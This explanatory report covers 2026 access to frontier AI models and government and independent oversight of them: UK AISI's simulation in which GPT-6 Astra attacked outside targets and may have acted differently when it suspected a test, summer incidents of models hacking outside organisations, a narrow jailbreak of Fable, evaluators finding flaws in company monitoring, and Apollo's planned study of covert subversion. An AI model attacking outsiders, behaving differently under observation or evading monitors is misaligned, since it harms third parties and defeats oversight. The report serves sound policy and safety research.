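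The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% reflects both willingness and skill, because only successful attacks of this kind count towards the percentage. A more skilful model would score higher even if it were no more inclined to attack. Help Net Security reports that Astra also had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the older models, which suggests that skill does not fully explain the rise.

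UK AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from one that believes its targets are real. Astra might have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could be hurt, or held back because it suspected a test. The institute called it "possible" that the model would attempt such behaviour outside a simulation, partly because models had already done so in real incidents. The 29.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use, where the classifiers are on and most users are asking for something else.

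At launch, by contrast, OpenAI had reported that its own tests showed Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both findings could be accurate, because coding tasks rarely give a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI designed its test to provide one. But OpenAI's claim alone would have misled customers about how Astra behaves during security work, which is what the restricted programmes offer it for.

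UK AISI published on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. It said that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and that companies may also need to sandbox models (run them in a sealed-off environment) and monitor them. It could recommend these measures to OpenAI but not require them.

### Europe without access

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the European Union had a detailed AI law but almost no access to the model. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, according to The Decoder, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI's head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the agency useful insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it.

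The EU's own bodies did not confirm that they had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to say whether it was in contact with Anthropic. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was talking to the company under a voluntary code of practice. The Commission did not answer when asked whether those talks included access to Mythos. UK AISI had by then tested the model and published its results.

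The Decoder blames a shortage of technical capacity more than overregulation. Anthropic had signed the EU's code of practice, so it was not refusing to deal with Brussels. But the AI Office had struggled to hire specialists because of rigid pay and slow recruitment. In June, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

The Commission's access to models depended heavily on the developer's willingness, not only on the AI Office's capacity. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber without waiting for the AI Office to build up its capacity. Anthropic had held "four to five meetings" with the Commission by then and had not agreed to anything, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*.

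Anthropic may also have had security concerns. When reporters asked how the Commission would protect a model like this, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May. Negotiations over the type and scope of access then took months, and American restrictions on foreign users complicated them further. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already available to others. According to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, ENISA received GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it.

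### What the AI Act allows

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describe powers that the AI Office can use in sequence:

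1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information that show whether a developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.
2. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself.
3. Under Article 93 it can request corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

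A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million.

A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how an evaluation works. It covers, among other things, the technical means by which a developer must give access and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Those experts could partly make up for the AI Office's staff shortage. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise on matters including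 model testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. In one group of requests, it asked about security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor models already on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said this group went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). The Commission enclosed guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation.

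The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly concern the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the companies also voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office judged insufficient. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not independently verified that report.

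Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. A similar argument arose over Mythos Preview in April. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, said that Anthropic would have had binding obligations if it had released the model on the European market. The Commission's guidelines are broader, counting even internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

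If the narrow reading is correct, a developer that keeps its most dangerous model to itself has fewer duties in Europe than one that sells a weaker model to everybody. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, so the disagreement has large practical consequences. The disagreement matters less for a model like Mythos 5, because supplying it to vetted organisations in Europe would probably count as putting it on the market.

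ENISA gained access to Mythos after enforcement began, but the law may not have been the reason. ENISA had been negotiating for access since the spring, and the Commission did not say whether political pressure had secured the deal. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency. The Commission holds the powers to evaluate and penalise developers, and it does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92 by early December.

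Martino Lena argues that access alone would not be enough. A developer decides what counts as "safe", which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and the law does not require it to disclose that it made these choices. She proposes a public classification of such choices, so that the AI Office could compare them across developers. Without something like this, an inspector could check every test result a company supplies and never learn that it had stopped testing early.

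### How the institutes compare

Other countries have testing institutes too. France launched INESIA in early 2025, Spain monitors AI through its agency AESIA, and Japan and Australia each have an AI safety institute. UK AISI signed an agreement with the Australian institute in May 2026 to share research and testing practice, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. An international network of institutes met in Seoul to work on common methods. Even with good methods, an institute can test only publicly available models unless it has a developer's agreement or the legal power to require access.

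The table compares the two national centres with the EU's two bodies.

| | CAISI, now CAISSI (US) | UK AISI | EU AI Office | ENISA (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Agreement with each developer |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release | No announced evaluation yet | Astra a week after launch, Mythos 5 about three months after |
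| Model version | Often with reduced or no safeguards | Often with cyber filters off | Commission can require technical access | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| Publication | Stopped by August 2026 | Frequent public reports | No model test published | No results announced with access |
| Power over developers | None to block a release | None to block a release | Can demand fixes, restrict a model and fine | None under the AI Act |

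The AI Office has the most legal power but the least visible experience of testing these models. UK AISI has that experience but depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, which can decline to hand over their next models. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either. Depending on developers also gives an institute a reason to soften its public criticism of them, though the Astra report suggests that UK AISI is willing to publish an unwelcome finding.

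If one of these testers found a serious danger a week before a launch, UK AISI and the American centre could warn the developer and their own governments, but the developer could still release the model. The AI Office could try to restrict the model in the EU, but it would first need access to it, and the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply because the model was not yet on the market.

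## Governments deciding who else gets access

When a government only tests a model, the developer still chooses who can use it. In 2026 the US government also began to influence that choice. In April it objected to Anthropic's plan to give access to a group of more companies, and in June it required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models.

### The April objection

In April Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, but the White House rejected the plan. About 50 organisations had access by then, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They included the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency.

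The reasons for the objection were security and computing capacity. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. New supply deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to add more. The administration feared that more users would limit the government's own access to the model.

Better vetting and stricter logins would reduce the security risk but not a shortage of computing power, which is as much a reason to refuse a well-defended hospital as a careless start-up. The government also had its own interest in keeping the list short, because it was a customer competing for the same computing power.

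The White House does not appear to have backed its objection with a legal order. On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, over twice as many as the White House had turned down. It is unclear whether officials had agreed by then or Anthropic went ahead without their agreement.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. He had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could make the US less competitive in AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The government had considered a 90-day review of new models, but the final order allows up to 30 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the shorter limit reportedly followed lobbying.

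The full text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting other officials, using a classified test of cyber abilities.
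2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protections for the developer's secrets and security.
3. Work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the partners receive the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can then have it before the public does, and this second wait could easily be longer than the first for ordinary customers.

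The executive order also leaves its main terms open. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* points out that "trusted partners" is undefined. The test for which models the framework covers is classified, so developers can't tell from public documents whether it applies to their next model, and the law firm expects they will have to ask the government.

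There is a good argument for giving the government some say in choosing partners. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and few small local institutions would qualify on that basis. In the same order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves it unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded services.

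Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. This stops officials from using the framework as the legal basis for a licence, but not from using another law. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing authority and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence under export law.

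### A framework outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed this and said the administration would discuss the framework with companies the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

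*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models, and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and it appears to have remained so into December.

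Keeping the test secret is reasonable. If the tasks were public, developers could train their models to pass, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the United States most. There seems to be less reason to keep the procedure secret. A hospital that wants to become a trusted partner needs to know where to apply and what to show, and one that has been excluded needs to know whether the government or the developer refused it.

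*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access to these models as quietly shifting from a matter of open politics to one of national security. The secret framework fits that description well.

A later agreement did little to fill the gap because it covers how companies supervise their models, not who receives them early, which is the framework's subject. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and risk reviews, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year.

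### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos-class model, on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

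Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, that this was the only way to ensure it complied. Its older models stayed available.

A ban by nationality is very hard to apply to a service like Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that foreign staff might reach the models indirectly, through a company's internal tools or software that sends requests automatically. An American bank with one foreign contractor could therefore have broken the rule even if nobody logged in to Claude. To keep serving US citizens, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request.

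The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, but said officials had described it only verbally. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to Anthropic, a demonstration had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as equally skilled.

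Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that requiring every developer to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak would therefore stop nearly all new releases. Instead of aiming for complete resistance, Anthropic had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult and to catch the successful ones through monitoring.

According to administration officials cited in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Amazon's cloud business was a launch partner in Glasswing and sold access to Anthropic's models, so Amazon had commercial reasons not to raise a false alarm. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relays a Politico report that Anthropic's chief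 executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Both accounts could be true, since a company can respond badly to a warning about a minor flaw. Anyone with the codebase could easily test Anthropic's technical claim by asking GPT-5.5 to examine the code. But the administration does not appear to have published its evidence, so outsiders have had to rely largely on Anthropic's description of a problem in its own product. Officials also had some reason to be sceptical of the company's assurances, because ten days before the order Anthropic had written that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone.

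### The list in Annex A

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for Anthropic's foreign employees and for organisations named in Annex A, along with their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". According to Bove, the list has over 100 organisations, all of them US-based companies or federal agencies.

For the next four days, an official list, rather than Anthropic's own choices, determined who could use Mythos 5. Glasswing had about 200 members in more than 15 countries before the order, and those based abroad seem to have had to wait.

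Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with weaker safeguards came back before the version with stronger ones. That makes some sense if the government was worried about filters failing. It could examine a hundred named organisations, whereas with Fable it had to trust Anthropic's classifiers to stop strangers from misusing it. But most of Fable's customers were not using it for security work, and they lost a general-purpose tool because of a dispute about cybersecurity.

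The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic said that it would give federal authorities its new models to test before release and assign research teams to the work. It also planned to agree with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and on how to respond to them. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether one narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

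Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, found it unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government, so other developers cannot tell what would protect them from a similar order. Users had the same models as before, but the government gained a promise of early access, which the executive order had only invited developers to offer.

### Whether an answer is an export

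Export law usually concerns goods, software or technical information that leaves the country. A user abroad sent text to Mythos and received text back, but never got the model's weights. According to an essay published by Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether the provider has "exported" anything in such a case.

Lutnick used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter:

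- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it inform a person that specific exports or transfers need a licence. According to News Times, the letter cited laws on civilian technology that could serve intelligence purposes.

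The ban on access by foreigners inside the United States relies on the concept of a "deemed export". American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as an export, even though nothing crosses a border. A typical example is an engineer showing restricted chip designs to a foreign colleague.

Applying export controls to an AI service requires deciding what the controlled item is. If it is the answer, a working exploit might need a licence while a recipe would not, and the developer would have to sort them. If it is use of the model, every answer needs a licence, including the recipe, and this was the effect of Lutnick's order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law against the "mere usage" of a model. Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case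 of the government using export controls on a particular frontier model.

Members of Congress also questioned the process. In a letter sent on 18 June, they asked the Commerce Department to identify every law it relied on and to explain how it evaluated models (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A month later, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

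Even a voluntary review of this kind might have been useful. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government to try to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Some officials had therefore helped test the model shortly before others barred it, and the testers could have told the Commerce Department how the new jailbreak compared with what they had already seen.

Anthropic complied, and the controls ended after 18 days. No court is known to have ruled on them, and the department can still try to apply the same legal theory to another model.

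### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It gave the model first to about 20 partners and shared their names with the government. Wingrove and Metz say that the US government approved the partners and that the preview was a response to a request from the administration. Telling officials who will get a model is a much smaller concession than letting them reject recipients, and public accounts don't make clear whether officials rejected anyone.

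Like Anthropic in April, OpenAI received a request and, as far as anyone has reported, no legal order. It complied, but Axios reports that the company called the government's reviews unsustainable. OpenAI promised wider access within weeks, and by August ordinary customers had GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard safeguards.

OpenAI's preview roughly followed the sequence in the executive order, with government review first, then partners known to officials, then the public. But it took place more than a month before the framework's deadline, when the agencies had not finished writing the procedure.

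The table compares these cases with the request about Britain's testers, which came to light in September.

| | April objection | June export controls | GPT-5.6 preview | Request about UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None reported | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | None reported | None reported |
| Notice | Before the 70 companies had access | None, three days after Fable's release | Before release | Before the developers shared new models |
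| Reasons | Security and computing capacity, reported by the press | Laws cited, but no explanation of the threat | Not published in detail | US testing and protection of US systems first |
| How it ended | Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June | Negotiation over 18 days | Wider release within weeks | Reported reversal after British lobbying |

None of the four ended with a decision by a court or an independent panel. In each, the people affected either negotiated with the officials who had made the demand or waited.

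The export order was by far the harshest measure, but also the only one that produced a document lawyers and Congress could examine. Bloomberg published the letter within four days, and critics could argue about the sections it cited. A private request is gentler but harder to challenge, because it may leave no written record and the company can say it acted by choice.

### Access for allies

The June order applied equally to a British government tester and a criminal in a hostile state, since both were foreign nationals. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. In August the British government ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to new models.

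Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners, which did not include UK AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for the exclusion but could not confirm it.

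Two weeks later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* both relay Politico's account.

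That last claim is hard to reconcile with earlier releases. UK AISI tested Fable's safeguards before its June launch and GPT-6 Astra before its September one. American testers may have gone first both times, but if so, the policy did not prevent British testing before release, whereas it apparently did for Mythos 5.1.

The executive order does not explain the delay either. It gives the government a 30-day head start over any other partner, but that had ended by 1 September, when Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. The remaining delay favoured American users over an allied government's testers, and the order contains no rule establishing that preference.

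There is a serious case for securing American systems first. If UK AISI found a new attack method with an American model, a leak from the institute could expose US networks before anyone had repaired them. But excluding the institute also put the Americans at a disadvantage, because the British testers had published much more than their US counterparts by then, and Washington could have used a warning about any danger they found before release. Chatham House objects more broadly that tight controls on a valuable technology do not fully prevent its spread, and that limits imposed just before release do not slow the development of new models.

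On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. The Business Times ran a Reuters report on the news, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Both reports rely on the Telegraph's, but later events support it, as UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and the model behind Mythos 5.2 before their releases in November.

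The institute regained access because a minister persuaded the US government, and the White House could make the same request again. Other allies may find it harder to persuade Washington. American restrictions had already slowed the EU cybersecurity agency's talks over Mythos 5.

### How voluntary the system is

On paper, a developer can ignore Executive Order 14409 and release any model it likes. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) find no penalties for staying out, but warn that a company that does so might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts or a place among the trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) goes further, suggesting that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice because refusal could damage a company's reputation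 and attract national security scrutiny.

Anthropic was already under some of that pressure. The Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of the company's models. On 5 June, according to Chatham House, a presidential directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that investors would worry about a government able to switch off the company's products.

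The events of June are the best available test. If Politico's report is right, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, Amodei resisted, and the Commerce Department then issued a compulsory order. His resistance may not have caused the order, since Amazon's warning was a separate concern. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 when the administration asked. Wingrove and Metz say OpenAI agreed under pressure, and it had just seen the government issue an order against a rival.

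Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic's expansion on 2 June was larger than the one the White House had refused in April, and nobody has shown that officials punished the company for it. The government also dropped both the export controls and the request about UK AISI fairly quickly, so companies and allies could still bargain with it.

Developers enter the framework voluntarily, but calling it "voluntary" is misleading about the government's influence over access, because when a request fails, officials can issue an export order that takes effect the same day. By October the government was also regularly vetting applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier together with the company.

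The Congressional Research Service describes the opposite weakness, that a dangerous model could miss review altogether if a major developer declined to take part or the secret threshold were too narrow. It says Congress could either keep the voluntary approach or require tests before release.

A law could leave developers with more freedom than they had in June. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent, set by statute and based on technical facts. Under such a law, the government could still delay a release, but the company would know the threshold, receive reasons and be able to appeal. The main difficulty is speed, because a month-long hearing is of little use if criminals are already exploiting a jailbreak. Congress could address this by allowing a short emergency suspension that lapses unless the government publishes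 its reasons or shows its evidence to a judge.

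## Independent researchers and assessors inside the companies

Government testers mostly receive a model and report on what it does. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also let a few researchers from outside organisations work inside the companies, where they could read internal code and records and talk to some staff. These embedded assessors can check things that prompting a model would not reveal, such as whether a company would notice its own model misbehaving. But the companies choose the assessors and set most of the terms, which vary widely.

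### Which access supports which finding

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the early argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Most outside auditors had "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model prompts and read its answers. The paper argued that they also needed "white-box" access to the model's weights and internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and tested it, such as training data, code and internal results.

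A researcher with an ordinary account can observe only how a model responds to prompts. This is enough to measure how often the model refuses, and getting past a safeguard once proves that it can be broken. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that the safeguard is secure, because the researcher may not have tried the right prompt.

Government testers often use a version of a model with reduced safeguards because it shows what the model can do. OpenAI pointed out in August that such tests do not measure how its public models ordinarily behave. The tests also do not show how often the safeguards fail.

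Access to a model's weights and internal activity helps testers explain its behaviour. With the weights, a tester can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the answer, and so search for jailbreaks much faster than by guessing. Brief retraining can show whether the model still has an ability that it refuses to use. The tester can also record the model's internal activity, suppress one pattern in it and see whether the behaviour changes.

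That last method could have helped UK AISI with GPT-6 Astra, which may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. If suppressing the activity linked to that recognition changed Astra's rate of attacks, the recognition was probably influencing its behaviour. But the tester would first have to identify the right activity, and could easily get this wrong.

Outsiders can check a developer's claims by reading company records and interviewing staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times. When it reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In May 2026 it published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.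 Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the survey's sample size and question framing made it weak evidence about risk. Testing the model could not have exposed this weakness, because it was in Anthropic's reasoning.

Attacks on the companies' monitoring systems come closest to a practical test of the 2024 argument. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, and that they also found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it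 had patched the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the nonprofits had not verified the fixes.

Both projects are stronger evidence for outside-the-box access than for access to weights, because a monitoring system is mostly ordinary software and procedures around the model. The case for access to weights is plausible, but there is less public evidence for it from inside these companies.

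An assessor also needs enough time to discover that something is missing. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the July attack on Hugging Face but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. There was still too much to read. Mother Jones reports that the team handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, found the agents' output often wrong, overconfident or short of key details.

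### METR's terms at Anthropic

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match this. But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that assessors would take them to a rival. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the assessors at work. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

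On 15 October Anthropic published terms for METR that were much closer to Amodei's promise. Six METR researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture are off limits.

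Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thought the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Only METR has these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator:

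- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- The second tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public.
- The third adds access like an employee's, with similar publication rights.

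Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That is a reasonable precaution against mistakes, but it also means Anthropic could block publication of the current outside review of biological misuse, one of the two main reasons for restricting these models.

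Excluding customer data protects the banks and hospitals whose code passes through Anthropic's systems. But it presumably also prevents METR from reading the logs that would show whether a vetted security firm kept to its agreed targets, so METR can say little about how well the restricted-access programmes police their members.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates the assessors' independence, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or end the examination. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that developers' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. METR and Redwood came close to confirming this when they said that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote,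 edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, though they stood by its findings. Money probably gives developers less leverage over METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access to the company's training records.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the published terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table combines these terms with press accounts.

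| Assessor | Task | Length | Materials | Staff contact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring records | Staff on an approved list; others only with OpenAI's knowledge | Two reports, with redactions |
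| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | None reported | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | None specified for this study | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Nothing about internal-only models |
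| Goodfire | Using models' internal activity to monitor and debug training | None reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works with OpenAI's researchers, its main audience | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding good results, and it can teach the model to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI selected the training run that METR will study, but METR sets its own priorities within it. The two have also agreed in principle on a second, broader study of monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

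Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that hard testing doesn't bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can judge the first claim only from training records, and it needs logs of what OpenAI's staff and agents did to judge the third.

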